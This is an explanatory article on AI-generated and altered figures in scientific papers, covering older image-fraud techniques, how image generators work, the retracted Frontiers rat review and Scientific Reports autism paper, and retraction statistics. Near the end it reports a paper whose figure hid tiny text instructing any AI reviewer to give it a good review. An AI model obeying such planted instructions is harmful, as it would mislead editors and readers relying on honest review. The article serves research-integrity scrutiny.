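# AI-generated images and figures in scientific papers

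## Why images count as evidence and how they were faked before AI

Generative AI models are programs that produce new text, sound or pictures after training on large collections of existing ones. Researchers can use them to make a figure for a scientific paper or to change part of one, and peer-reviewed journals have published a number of such figures since 2024. Some were merely bad illustrations, while others were real photographs that an author had altered without disclosing it. The most serious case is a picture of an experiment that never took place, because readers treat certain pictures in papers as evidence. They already did this long before AI, and some authors were already faking such pictures then.

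### Three kinds of figure

An explanatory image is a diagram or drawing that authors use to illustrate an idea, not as evidence. One example is a sketch of a cell membrane with arrows showing how a hormone's signal passes into the cell. Such a sketch can mislead a student if it contains an error, but no result depends on it.

A data visualization is a plot, chart or heat map computed from a dataset, such as a bar chart of average tumour weight in treated and untreated mice. Anyone who has the dataset can redraw the chart and compare it with the published version.

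Primary research images, such as micrographs (photographs taken through a microscope), X-rays and patient photographs, are themselves data. *SILA* (2022), a paper on software for analysing scientific images, gives an example of photography producing a key result: Photo 51, the X-ray diffraction image that showed the structure of DNA. There is usually no table of numbers behind such an image, so a reader who wants to check it needs the raw file (the unprocessed original from the instrument or camera) or must repeat the experiment. These images are common. *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* (Jambor, Antonietti and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 8 million images from biomedical papers in which photographs, including microscope and radiology images, made up 22.7% of figures.

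### Reading a western blot and a micrograph

The western blot is a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands. Kroon, Breuer and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *Blind spots on western blots*. A researcher loads protein mixtures onto a gel, one sample to a lane, next to a marker containing proteins of known size. An electric field pulls the proteins through the gel, and smaller ones travel further. The researcher transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that binds the protein of interest, then a second antibody that binds the first and carries an enzyme or a fluorescent tag. A detector records a band wherever the enzyme or tag ends up. The band's position indicates the protein's size, and its darkness indicates the amount.

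Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowers the level of a protein in cancer cells. The figure has two lanes, "untreated" and "drug", and the band in the drug lane is paler. That alone proves little, since the researcher may have loaded less material into that lane. So a second strip below, the loading control, shows a protein that cells make in fairly constant amounts, often beta-actin. If its two bands are equally dark, the reader can attribute the paler band to the drug rather than to uneven loading.

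Researchers often quantify the difference between bands by measuring how dark each one is. *Misconduct Detection* (Brookes, 2025) gives the example of a blot in which one lane measures 9,594.5 units and its neighbour 6,990.3, about 27% less. The method works only over a roughly tenfold range, and it can't measure a band that has turned solid black.

Readers rarely see the whole blot. Kroon and colleagues found that, of 551 papers from leading neuroscience and cell biology journals, more than 90% showed only cropped blots, usually a narrow strip around the band of interest. More than 95% showed no size marker in any blot. Cropping saves space, but it hides the extra bands that would show the antibody had stuck to the wrong protein. It also leaves a forger little to imitate, because the published evidence for a claim may be a row of grey smudges a few millimetres high.

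To read a micrograph, the reader needs the scale bar, which gives the size of what is shown, and the legend, which names the tissue and explains which substance each colour marks. If blue marks DNA and green marks a certain protein, green lying over blue suggests that the protein is in the cell nucleus. The reader can then compare treated and untreated samples much as with a blot. Published micrographs also often lack information the reader needs. In the 580 papers that Jambor and colleagues checked, only about half of those in physiology and cell biology, and 28% of those in plant science, gave scale bars with dimensions for every image.

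### Why a picture serves as proof

Frow (2012), in *Drawing a Line*, traces the practice to the seventeenth century. The chemist Robert Boyle described his experiments in such detail that distant readers could feel they had watched them, which the historian Steven Shapin named "virtual witnessing". A photograph serves the same purpose and seems to require less trust, since it is formed by light from the specimen rather than by the author's hand. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this ideal "mechanical objectivity". *Made real*, an essay on nineteenth-century scientific illustration, objects that their emphasis on self-recording devices draws attention away from the messy process of reproducing images by lithograph and engraving, which involved a good deal of handwork.

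Another reason to trust images was that the smears, specks and uneven background of a real blot were laborious to fake before digital editing. A clean picture also suggested a careful worker. Frow found that journal editors in the 2000s defended this link between image quality and skill at the bench, which software had begun to break. An editorial in *Nature* held that "slightly dirty images reflect the real world".

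Even an honest image is weaker evidence than it looks. Authors choose which image to print, and Frow notes that they often choose the best of many. Some images that look like primary research images are data visualizations by the definitions above. In *Conducted properly, published incorrectly*, Callaerts, Hocquet and Wieber interviewed a technician whose instrument records proteins as peaks on a graph. The technician presents the result as an artificial picture of a gel because colleagues find that easier to read.

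Their title comes from an inquiry at ETH Zurich into blots from the laboratory of the plant biologist Olivier Voinnet, who had to retract several papers. Commenters had marked identical fragments in one of the published blots, some moved or inverted. The investigators used the phrase to mean that they trusted the research but not the published images. Someone may have done the experiment behind a false picture, but the picture no longer gives the reader a reason to believe it.

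### The older fakes and their traces

Photoshop and similar programs made images easy to alter, and online submission gave editors digital files that they could enlarge and inspect. In 1989–90, 2.5% of the misconduct cases that the US Office of Research Integrity opened involved image manipulation. By 2007–08, according to Frow, the share was 68%.

Most checks for faked images rely on film grain, sensor noise and smears being random. Separate exposures of separate specimens will not match speck for speck, so if the specks match, someone has copied all or part of an image.

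The simplest way to fake an image is to reuse a picture of one experiment and label it as another. In a 2005 paper in *Science*, the South Korean stem-cell researcher Woo-Suk Hwang presented overlapping photographs of a single colony as different stem-cell lines. Finding the same cells along the edges of two pictures reveals the overlap.

Images can also be duplicated within a single figure, and the author may flip, rotate or resize the copy to disguise it. Brookes, a heart researcher who has reported suspect images since 2011, describes how to check for this by tinting two panels different colours and laying one over the other to see whether they align pixel by pixel. An exact copy may be accidental. In Brookes's experience, an accident becomes less plausible the more the copy has been changed, and rotation by an angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees strongly suggests intent.

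Splicing joins pieces of different images, typically lanes from different gels, so that they look like one image. It leaves a seam where the background changes abruptly. Raising the contrast makes the seam easier to see, as does tilting an old LCD monitor. A pasted band may also have a different range of greys from its neighbours, so that its darkest pixels are not fully black. Many journals allow splicing if the authors mark the join with a line and explain it.

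Cloning copies a small area of a picture to another place in the same picture, either to add a band or a cell or to cover an unwanted one with clean background. This leaves a repeated patch. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) reproduces a blot of ten protein samples in which the last two lanes appear to contain the identical band.

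Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers or authorship on them, did all this in bulk. *Image Integrity screening in biomedical research publication* (Christopher, 2023) shows examples of a mill's stock images side by side, taken from a liver cancer paper and an eye cancer paper, both since retracted.

### How common it was: the 2016 survey

In the best-known measurement from before generative AI, Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist then at Stanford, checked 20,621 papers by eye. The papers were published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. All contained the term "Western blot", but Bik checked every photographic image, not only the blots. Her two co-authors then independently reviewed each suspect figure. A paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of the papers she had flagged.

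They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 230 of these, the same panel appeared twice under different labels. Another 356 contained a shifted, rotated or reversed copy, and 196 contained altered images, such as cloned bands. The yearly rate stayed under 2% before 2003 and was close to or above 4% afterwards. Rates by journal ranged from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected images before publication, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. The team also checked 2,425 other papers by authors whose work contained duplications, and found duplications in 11.1% of them.

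The 3.8% is not a rate of fraud, because the team could not determine intent and thought the simple duplications were mostly honest errors. It also doesn't cover all bad images, since the team compared pictures only within a single paper, left out charts, did not count splices and could not know how many copies they had missed. The jump in 2003 may be partly due to the poor resolution of older figures. Later surveys of narrower samples found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) cites 16% for one toxicology journal and 19% for animal studies of depression, and itself found 40% for animal studies of a type of brain haemorrhage.

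### Who checks a figure

Journal editors decide whether a submitted paper deserves review, choose the reviewers and make the final decision. Some journals also check the images. In 2002, the *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening every image in provisionally accepted papers, and its staff told Frow that about a quarter of manuscripts contained improper manipulation. Most authors could supply an acceptable replacement image. The journal rejected the 1% of manuscripts in which the manipulation affected the interpretation of the data. Many publishers now also run software that searches for duplicated images.

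Peer reviewers are scientists in the same field who judge whether the methods are sound and the data support the conclusions. They generally assume the figures are genuine and are not trained in image forensics, the examination of images for signs of copying or alteration. In *Data Integrity in Scientific Research*, Bik told Oh that reviewers tend to skim complex figures with many panels.

After publication, image sleuths do most of the checking. They are often volunteers, and they search the literature for faulty or faked pictures. Most post their findings on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper under a real name, under a pseudonym drawn from Latin species names, or with no name once a moderator approves. PubPeer cannot correct papers, but making problems public seems to prompt journals to act. Brookes compared 274 papers he had criticised on a blog with 220 he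 had not yet posted about when legal threats closed it. Journals had corrected or retracted the first group seven times as often. Brookes did not assign the papers at random, so the blogged ones may have been the worse cases.

The journal can then ask the authors for raw files, while their university normally handles any inquiry into misconduct. If the journal acts, it publishes a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Retractions are rarer than corrections. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) followed 59 papers with duplicated images from one journal. The journal corrected 41, retracted 5 and took no action on 13.

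### How an image generator works

Many current image generators are diffusion models. To build one, engineers add random noise in varying amounts to a huge collection of captioned pictures, then train a neural network to estimate the noise in each picture from the noisy version and its caption. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and converts the user's prompt into numbers that steer the network. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and these two steps repeat until a picture remains. Other systems build the image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already in place. Both methods generate an image without a specimen or camera.

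The same technique can produce an AI-edited image, which is a real picture with some part changed. The user marks an area and describes what should be there. The program fills that area with noise, then turns the noise into a picture while keeping the surrounding pixels fixed, so that the new part matches the lighting and grain of the original. Some tools need only a written instruction and redraw the whole picture, which may change small details in places the user never mentioned.

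Either way, the program computes new pixels instead of copying existing ones. Two bands in a generated blot resemble each other about as much as two real bands do, and their specks don't match. A filled-in area may have no hard seam. Duplicates can still appear, because a forger may use one generated panel twice and models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. Generated images can also carry statistical traces, but these differ from the signs sleuths learned to look for.

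Bik gave Oh the example of more than 400 papers from a single paper mill, which sleuths caught in 2020 because their blots had tadpole-shaped bands on identical backgrounds. With an AI image generator, the mill could have given each paper a different background.

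## The rat figure in Frontiers, 2024

In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article illustrated entirely with explanatory images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The images were so plainly wrong that readers were mocking them within two days, and the publisher retracted the article on the third day.

*Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024) summarised research on the stem cells in the testes that give rise to sperm. Its three authors worked in spine surgery at a hospital in Xi'an, China. The journal received the manuscript on 17 November 2023, accepted it on 28 December and published it on 13 February 2024. The article was a review and reported no original experiments, so no result depended on the pictures.

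### The three figures

Figure 1 is a drawing of a rat sitting upright, but its caption describes cultured cells: "Spermatogonial stem cells, isolated, purified and cultured from rat testes". In her Science Integrity Digest blog post *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis* (2024), Elisabeth Bik, by then a research integrity consultant, counted four enormous testicles, twice the number a rat has. Gizmodo's *Science Journal That Published 'Rat Dck' AI Gibberish Speaks Out* reported "at least three". The penis looks more than twice the size of the animal's body and runs off the edge of the picture.

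Most of the labels are not words, though "rat" is correct. The nonsense labels include "testtomcels", "senctolic" and "iollotte sserotgomar". The label on the penis reads "Dissilced", according to Gizmodo's *Rat Dck Among Gibberish AI Images Published in Science*. An inset shows "sterrn cells" in a Petri dish with what Bik took for a serving spoon. The article's text indicates roughly what the figure needed to show. Guo and colleagues explain that the stem cells lie against the outer membrane of the tiny tubules inside the testis. Researchers cut out the tubules, break them up with enzymes and grow the loose cells in culture.

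Figure 2 was meant to show the JAK/STAT pathway, a chain of reactions through which a signal outside a cell changes which genes are active inside it. The caption lists the steps in a sensible order. A signal molecule binds to a receptor on the cell surface and activates enzymes called JAKs, which attach phosphate groups to the receptor. Proteins called STATs then gather there, and the JAKs attach phosphate groups to them too. The STATs pair up, move into the nucleus and switch genes on. A reader can't follow any of this in the picture, which Bik compared to a doughnut with coloured sprinkles. Some of its labels look like mangled versions of terms in the caption. "Signal bıidimg the recetein" is presumably "signal binding the receptor", and "dimimeriom eme" may stand for "dimerization". Others, such as "Sinkecler" and "proprounization", don't correspond to any term.

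Figure 3 has four panels. According to its caption, reproduced in Freethought Blogs' *What happens when you farm out your scientific illustrations to an AI* (2024), they show the pathway's role in the stem cells' proliferation, their surroundings, their development into other tissues and their migration. A diagram of each role would need to show what acts on what, but Bik saw "a bunch of pizzas with pink salami and blue tomatoes".

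### What the disclosure achieved

Straight after the first reference to Figure 1, the authors wrote in brackets, "Images in this article were generated by Midjourney". Frontiers allowed AI-generated figures at the time. According to VICE's *Scientific Journal Publishes AI-Generated Rat with Gigantic Penis In Worrying Incident*, its policy required authors to disclose such figures and check that they were accurate. The authors disclosed theirs but clearly had not checked their accuracy.

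Readers learn from a disclosure how someone made an image. This matters fairly little for an explanatory image, because hand-drawn diagrams can also be wrong and readers mainly need to know whether the diagram is right. The origin of a primary research image matters a great deal, since a generated micrograph shows no specimen. But a forger has no reason to disclose that an image was generated, so a disclosure rule protects readers least where a fake would do the most harm.

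Disclosing the use of Midjourney may even have weakened the checking. Jingbo Dai of Northwestern University, one of the two peer reviewers, told VICE that he reviewed only the scientific aspects of a paper. Since the authors had cited Midjourney, he said, "it's the publisher's responsibility to make the decision". But the publisher's policy made the authors responsible for accuracy.

The disclosure did prevent an argument over whether AI had made the images, which can take a long time to settle. *Academ-AI* (2024) collects cases of suspected AI use, mostly papers with leftover chatbot phrases and no disclosure. Formal corrections in these cases came a median of 104 days after publication, and only one of five made the article comply with the publisher's rules on declaring AI use.

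### Where the process failed

The figures began to circulate on X on Thursday 15 February. In one of the first posts, quoted by the Daily Dot, a user asked how Figure 1 had got past a peer reviewer. Bik wrote the same day that apparently neither the editor nor the reviewers had looked at the figures at all. Ars Technica's *Scientists aghast at bizarre AI rat with huge genitals in peer-reviewed article* (2024) reported that Frontiers had posted an expression of concern. VICE also saw a notice on the paper that said Frontiers had corrected it and a new version would follow, but did not describe the correction.

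No new version appeared. On Friday the journal published *Retraction* (2024), a short notice that cites concerns about "the nature of its AI-generated figures" and a failure to meet the journal's standards of rigour. It does not explain how the article was accepted. Frontiers said in a separate announcement, *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), that one of the reviewers had "raised valid concerns about the figures" and asked for revisions, but the authors did not respond and the journal published the paper anyway.

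So Bik was wrong about at least one reviewer. Frontiers did not name the person, but Dai's remarks suggest that it was the other reviewer, Binsila Krishnan of India's National Institute of Animal Nutrition and Physiology. Peer review had found the problem, but no one made sure that the authors dealt with it before the paper went forward.

A month later Fred Fenter, the chief executive editor of Frontiers, said in Business Insider's *An AI-generated rat with a giant penis highlights a growing crisis* (2024) that "human error" had let the paper through the checks that normally ensure authors address every reviewer comment. He did not say whose error it was. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the "continued use" of images that broke the guidelines "went unnoticed". A reviewer had noticed the figures, so this fits the earlier statement only if what went unnoticed was the authors' failure to replace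 them. The whole account comes from the publisher. The editor and the authors did not answer VICE, and the corresponding author, Dingjun Hao, did not answer Business Insider.

Fenter said that Frontiers had added new checks, revised its AI policy to clarify what it forbids, and begun developing software to detect AI-generated text and images. He did not describe the checks. The company had announced 600 job cuts in January, about 30% of its staff, and Fenter denied that the cuts had affected peer review or the compliance checks.

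The retraction notice mentions only the figures, but the paper would have been unsound even with better ones. The middle of the review contains a passage of laboratory instructions, which a commenter on Bik's blog suspected came from a language model. One sentence in the passage lists the same four enzymes twice. Guo and colleagues also describe leucovorin as an alkylating agent, a type of drug that damages DNA, when it is a form of folate that doctors give to protect patients from certain chemotherapy drugs. To support a statement about how STAT proteins pair up, they cite a 1994 paper that they had cited earlier for a method of transplanting cells into testes. These problems don't prove that a machine wrote the text, but they all fall under the scientific aspects that Dai said he did review.

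The blogger Leonid Schneider (2024) alleges in *Schneider Shorts 23.02.2024* that a paper mill produced the review. He points to an earlier paper by Hao that a journal had retracted because its western blots resembled those in many other publications. That retraction is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence of where the review came from. Schneider also objects that Frontiers deleted the review as well as retracting it, contrary to the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. Frontiers had indeed removed the review, but by March 2026 it was online again with "RETRACTED" in its title.

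### Bik's inference about better fakes

Bik's post is best known for arguing that, if figures this bad could pass peer review so easily, "more realistic-looking AI-generated figures have likely already ...".

The reasoning seems sound for peer review, because a check that lets an absurd picture through is unlikely to stop a convincing one. It later emerged, however, that a reviewer had caught the rat figure and an administrative lapse had let it through. This weakens the figure as evidence that reviewers don't look, but it matters less for the prediction than one might expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers object to 90% of absurd figures and 10% of realistic fakes, and that the journal fails to follow up 5% of their objections. Of 1,000 absurd figures, 100 pass because nobody objects and 45 more pass despite an objection. Of 1,000 realistic fakes, 900 pass because nobody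 objects and 5 more pass despite an objection. If the journal followed up every objection, as Frontiers needed to do after the rat, it would stop those 45 absurd figures but only 5 of the 905 realistic fakes, which are the kind that worried Bik.

The number of fakes in print also depends on how many people submit them, which can't be estimated from the rat figure. The paper named the tool used to make it, which a forger would not do. The case doesn't give a pass rate even for absurd figures, since nobody knows how many others journals rejected. Nonsense had also been published before. According to Business Insider, the publishers Springer and IEEE retracted more than 120 computer-generated gibberish papers in 2014, years before the current image generators. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the website Retraction Watch, called such cases "mind-numbingly routine".

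Bik had better evidence from her earlier work. In *How I started my science integrity career*, the slides for a later talk, she put the share of possibly fraudulent papers in her 2016 survey at 2%. By then she also attributed 600 papers to the paper mill with the tadpole-shaped bands. Many people were clearly willing to fake images, and reviewers had been passing their work for years, so it would have been surprising if none of them had used an image generator by February 2024. This supports Bik's prediction that such figures probably existed, but it does not show that they were common.

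She also claimed in the post that people could no longer tell a fake photo from a real one, basing this on a *New York Times* quiz. The quiz is weak evidence of whether a pathologist can recognise a false micrograph.

The fakes that people find are also a poor sample of the ones that exist. Klug and Pietsch (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence help for scientific illustration?*, note that AI-made illustrations look attractive at first glance, but that single details may then give them away. A picture without such details attracts no attention. Frontiers credited "the crowdsourcing dynamic of open science" for the quick correction, as VentureBeat's *Science journal retracts peer reviewed article containing AI generated nonsensical images* reports, but the figure drew a crowd because the rat was funny. Journals acted much more slowly on the subtler problems that Bik found in her survey.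 She reported the faulty papers to them in 2015, and they had corrected or retracted 35% by 2020 and only 59% by 2025.

### Citations since the retraction

In March 2026 the article's page showed 31 citations, 499,800 views and 49,100 downloads. Almost all the citations must date from after the retraction, since the paper was retracted after only three days. The count does not separate papers that rely on the review from papers that discuss the scandal, though there are signs that some do the latter. The retraction notice has 14 citations of its own, and it contains no biology to rely on. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), which describes an AI system for bioinformatics, lists the rat paper with "RETRACTED" in front of the title. Its reference list also includes a study of retractions in medical imaging and several papers on automated research, so it probably cites the rat paper as a warning.

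Retracted papers usually collect fewer citations, and the authors who cite them usually seem unaware of the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) followed a random sample of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Just over half had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, and the median was one such citation. The researchers also tried to determine how the citing authors used these papers, but could confirm only 24 citations, too few for a reliable rate. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results.

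## The autism figure in Scientific Reports, 2025, and the count of other cases

On 19 November 2025, 21 months after the rat figure appeared, *Scientific Reports* published a paper with an equally absurd explanatory image. The journal belongs to Springer Nature and is one of the largest in the world. Two reviewers had supported the paper, whereas a reviewer had objected to the rat figure. The journal added a warning to the paper on 28 November and retracted it in December.

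### The figure and the study behind it

*Bridging the gap*, written solely by Shimei Jiang of Anhui Vocational College of Press and Publishing in China, proposed an AI system that would help doctors diagnose autism and would explain its results to them and to carers. Figure 1 shows a woman and a small child with a bicycle that has an unusable seat. The child points at nothing identifiable. The woman's legs pass through the object she is sitting on, which Telescoper's blog post *More AI garbage* describes as a table and No Breakthroughs' newsletter article *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* describes as a slab of concrete.

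The label "AUTISM" seems to refer to a small ball just outside someone's brain. Other labels include "Factor Fexcectorn", "runctitional" and "Tol LIne storee". Readers have transcribed another label differently, as "frymblal" in Telescoper's post and "Frymbial" in the title of an Emory University library post, *Medical Frymbial*.

As with the rat, no result depended on the picture. Jiang's evidence was a dataset of 120 samples, analysed with TabPFNMix, a published model that makes predictions from tables of data. Nick Erickson, who is listed on the model's public pages, told No Breakthroughs that Jiang's description of it contained two mistakes. Jiang expanded "PFN" as "pattern fitted network" instead of "prior fitted network", and called the model suitable for large datasets, when it works only on small ones.

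Erickson nevertheless thought the model was a reasonable choice for so few samples and would likely beat the alternatives Jiang compared it with. But Erickson had "only barely glanced at the paper" and was commenting on the tool rather than the medical claim. For a diagnostic test, 120 samples are very few. If a researcher set aside a fifth of them to measure accuracy, as is common, the test set would have only 24 samples, and each additional mistake would lower the score by about four percentage points.

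Commenters on PubPeer questioned the figure, the data and the description of the model. They also suspected that some of the references did not exist, but No Breakthroughs found them all online. Several readers thought that a language model had written part of the text. Erickson thought this was probably true of the background description. The Emory post presumed that the reviewers had used AI too, but offered no evidence.

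The author's background was also puzzling. NeuroDojo's *More A.I. slop with the autism bicycle* (2025) reports finding no other papers by Jiang and describes Jiang's college as centred on publishing, design and politics. The blogger did find two retracted papers by another member of the college's staff, but they don't explain how this paper came to be written.

### The journal's account

Jiang did not reply to No Breakthroughs, but Springer Nature replied unusually quickly with a statement from Rafal Marszalek, the journal's editor-in-chief, who said that the journal had "confirmed concerns around the methodology and one of the figures" and was retracting the paper. Two independent reviewers had assessed it over two rounds and supported acceptance. The journal had also checked other papers handled by the same editor, found the editor's record sound and concluded that this was "a case of human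 error".

Frontiers had used the same phrase about the rat figure, but it could name the step that failed, which was making the authors answer a reviewer's comment. Marszalek did not say what the error was. Because the journal keeps peer review confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer questioned the figure in the first round. If the figure was in the version that the two reviewers and the editor read, all three let it through. The case therefore supports Bik's low opinion of figure checking better than the rat case did.

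The journal's size may be part of the explanation. In *Scientific Reports 2025*, the image sleuth Sholto David reports that it published 32,181 papers in 2024 and 47,363 in 2025, or about 130 a day. Springer Nature had answered earlier criticism by saying it had added almost 200 full-time employees to its initial checks and its research integrity team. David finds it hard to believe that the journal raised both the number of papers and their quality. One ridiculous figure among 47,000 papers can't show whether quality changed, since a journal that doubled its output with the same error rate would publish twice as many bad papers. David's PubPeer comments on well over 100 of the journal's 2025 papers are better evidence of their quality.

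Scientific Reports added a warning to the article nine days after publication, which NeuroDojo called "practically lightning speed" for academic publishing. But readers of the article learned from the warning only that editors were considering criticisms, although Marszalek had already told a newsletter of the decision to retract.

The preprint server Research Square withdrew an earlier version of the paper on 8 December. The withdrawal notice, *WITHDRAWN* (2025), states that *Scientific Reports* retracted the published paper that month, so the retraction came 12 to 19 days after publication. The notice's link to the retraction contains another journal's code and the year 2022, so it appears to lead to an unrelated article.

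Marszalek's statement does not mention AI. Anyone sorting retractions by the publisher's stated reasons would classify this one under methodology or a faulty figure, even though the paper became famous for its AI-generated picture.

### Other papers with generated figures

According to AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026), journals retracted two papers in 2024 because AI-generated figures showed biologically impossible structures. The rat review fits that description. Such scandals are a small part of the use of image generators in journals, because authors now also declare generated figures openly. Four papers from 2026 include such declarations, and nothing in them suggests misconduct.

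*Gut Microbiome-Driven Strategies to Overcome Immunotherapy Resistance in Microsatellite-Stable Colorectal Cancer*, a review in the journal *Cancers*, is the case most like the rat paper. All three of the illustrations it lists were drawn with ChatGPT. It says that the researchers decided what each figure should contain, gave the program detailed instructions over several rounds and checked the results. The rat paper also disclosed its tool, so the difference lies in the checking, which a reader can test by comparing the diagrams with the biology in the text.

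*Multi-Response Optimization of Controlled Germination Conditions Enhances Functional and Bioactive Properties*, a study of the Andean grain kañiwa in *Molecules*, contains two conceptual diagrams and a summary picture made with generative AI. The authors say in their AI statement that, while revising the paper, they replaced its location map with one they made in mapping software. They do not say how they made the first map, but mentioning the replacement in that statement suggests that a generator had drawn it. The change makes sense, because a plausible-looking coastline or border on a map of a real place may be wrong. They made their contour plots, which are data visualizations, in a statistics program.

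*Solid-Ejecta Morphology and Elemental Composition During Thermal Runaway*, published in *Materials*, examines the particles that lithium-ion batteries eject when they overheat. ChatGPT produced a preliminary layout and some elements of one schematic, which the authors then revised by hand. They state that they did not use generative AI to make or alter any experimental data, including their electron microscope results. This separates the explanatory image from the primary research images, though only the authors' statement supports the distinction. Li and Tay, in *Why emerging infectious diseases are becoming more complex in the twenty-first century*, likewise declare that ChatGPT helped to make their schematic artwork. Their article uses no data, so AI-generated evidence is not a concern.

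A search for "ChatGPT" can find only papers that disclose its use. Counting these declarations would therefore give a minimum for the use of generated explanatory images, but it would be almost useless for estimating how often evidence is fabricated.

Suspected fakes of primary research images are plentiful, but those in David's review look like the older kinds. David alleges that a breast cancer paper contains overlapping pictures labelled as different patients, and that a photograph of rocks in a mining paper contains several copied areas. The strongest accusation of fabrication concerns a paper on algae extracts that kill mosquito larvae, which includes a comet assay, a test in which damaged DNA trails out of a cell like a comet's tail. David thinks someone drew the comets in Photoshop or a similar program, but the journal had not acted on this suspicion when David wrote. Some other authors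 called the overlaps in their papers honest errors, and the journal corrected several.

David attributes none of these images to generative AI. This is only weak evidence that *Scientific Reports* published no AI-generated micrographs in 2025, because David mainly looks for repeated areas, sometimes with software. The image integrity consultant Mike Rossner told Chemistry World that AI-generated images lack such traces.

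### What retraction records measure

*Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2025) is the most direct attempt to count other cases. The team started with the Retraction Watch Database, which held 56,716 entries in October 2024. In 8,002 of these, the recorded reason for retraction contained the word "image". Because retraction notices often give too little detail, the team kept only papers that users had discussed on PubPeer. After they removed duplicates, 2,078 papers remained.

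| Feature of the retracted paper | Number | Share of 2,078 |
|---|---|---|
| Image duplication | 1,827 | 87.9% |
| Image reused from another article | 1,241 | 59.7% |
| Problem in a gel or blot image | 1,074 | 51.7% |
| Attributed to a paper mill | 982 | 47.3% |
| Computer- or AI-generated manipulation | 1 | 0.05% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The single case in the last row shows how rarely anyone had established computer generation as the reason for an image-related retraction by late 2024, but not how often authors had used it. The row covers both AI and other computer-generated manipulation, so even that case may not involve a modern image generator.

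The count may have missed a case. AIhub's two retractions both date from 2024, and the rat review was retracted in February of that year. Unless the other came after early October, at least one of them fell outside the selection or into another category. The study also came early. At the pace at which journals handled the papers Bik had reported, most fakes made with the image generators of 2023 would not yet have been retracted by October 2024. The database had grown to over 64,000 retractions by spring 2026, according to Retraction Watch, but that total doesn't show how many of the new entries involve generated images.

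Sorting retractions by cause also requires judgement. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the blog of the publisher MDPI, says that staff assigned each 2025 retraction to one broad category, using the database's keywords and their own judgement of which breach was most serious. Because each paper gets only one category, a generated figure is not counted when the same paper has a worse fault.

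Another paper in *Scientific Reports*, on using DNA codes for computer security, is hard to classify. The journal's *Retraction Note* lists nonsensical phrases, references that don't exist and a figure in which thymine, one of the four bases of DNA, appears twice. A language model could have produced the phrases and references, and an image generator could have repeated the label, but a careless author could also have made these errors by copying and pasting. The list of concerns does not mention AI, so a researcher who counted the paper as an AI case would be guessing.

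The term "AI-related" adds to the confusion because it can cover two different groups. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, a review of withdrawn AI literature, uses it in its introduction for both publications about AI, going back to 1960, and retractions that result from misusing AI. The Retraction Watch page with *‘Give this paper a good review’* also reports the retraction of a survey about generative AI and confidence at work. The journal retracted it because its author would not share the data, not because AI had produced them.

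The case in that headline is even harder to classify, because the misconduct involved both AI and a figure but did not require an AI-generated image. The sleuth Nick Brown found an instruction hidden in a paper's figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. It told any AI system reviewing the paper to give it a good review. The publisher retracted the paper, which had appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*.

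### Counts of AI text and invented references

More studies have counted undisclosed AI use in text than in images. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that detection software classified 195 of 7,251 open-access medical articles, or 2.7%, as containing AI-generated text. The rate was 6.7% among invited commentaries and 2.2% among original research articles. It generally rose from January 2022. The rise is more informative than the level, because false alarms at a constant rate would produce a level above zero but no upward trend.

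Only fifteen articles included a disclosure that a language model was used, and the software flagged six of them. Some of the other nine may have involved AI only for polishing sentences, which would leave little to detect. Still, the software missed most of the articles with disclosed AI use, so 2.7% is not the share of authors who used it. The study's low disclosure rate of 3.1% is those six articles as a share of the 195 that the software flagged.

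A far higher figure comes from orthopaedics. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* cites Sweeney and colleagues, who reported AI-generated content in 89.8% of 196 articles from ten leading journals. All ten journals required disclosure, but only 1.0% of the articles included a disclosure. The citing paper warns that the real share may be lower because detectors often wrongly flag heavily edited prose. It also suggests that some authors don't know whether they must report using AI to correct their grammar.

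The two estimates differ by a factor of 33. The articles come from different fields and journals, and detectors can differ in how much suspicious text they require before flagging an article. Without knowing the error rates on these articles, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference between authors. Neither estimate measures how common generated images are, because using ChatGPT to improve a paragraph does not imply fabricating a blot.

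Invented references are easier to count because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Retraction Watch reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers in the medical index PubMed, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team had to use AI to separate invented works from real ones with shortened titles, so the count has some error. Readers can check a suspected case by looking up the reference, as No Breakthroughs did for the autism paper, but they have no catalogue of real specimens to check a micrograph against.

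### Why there is no reliable rate for images

The known cases were discovered because the images were visibly wrong, like the rat, or because the researchers admitted using AI. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports such an admission about an altered photograph in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A forger who generates a plausible western blot and doesn't disclose it would not be discovered in either way.

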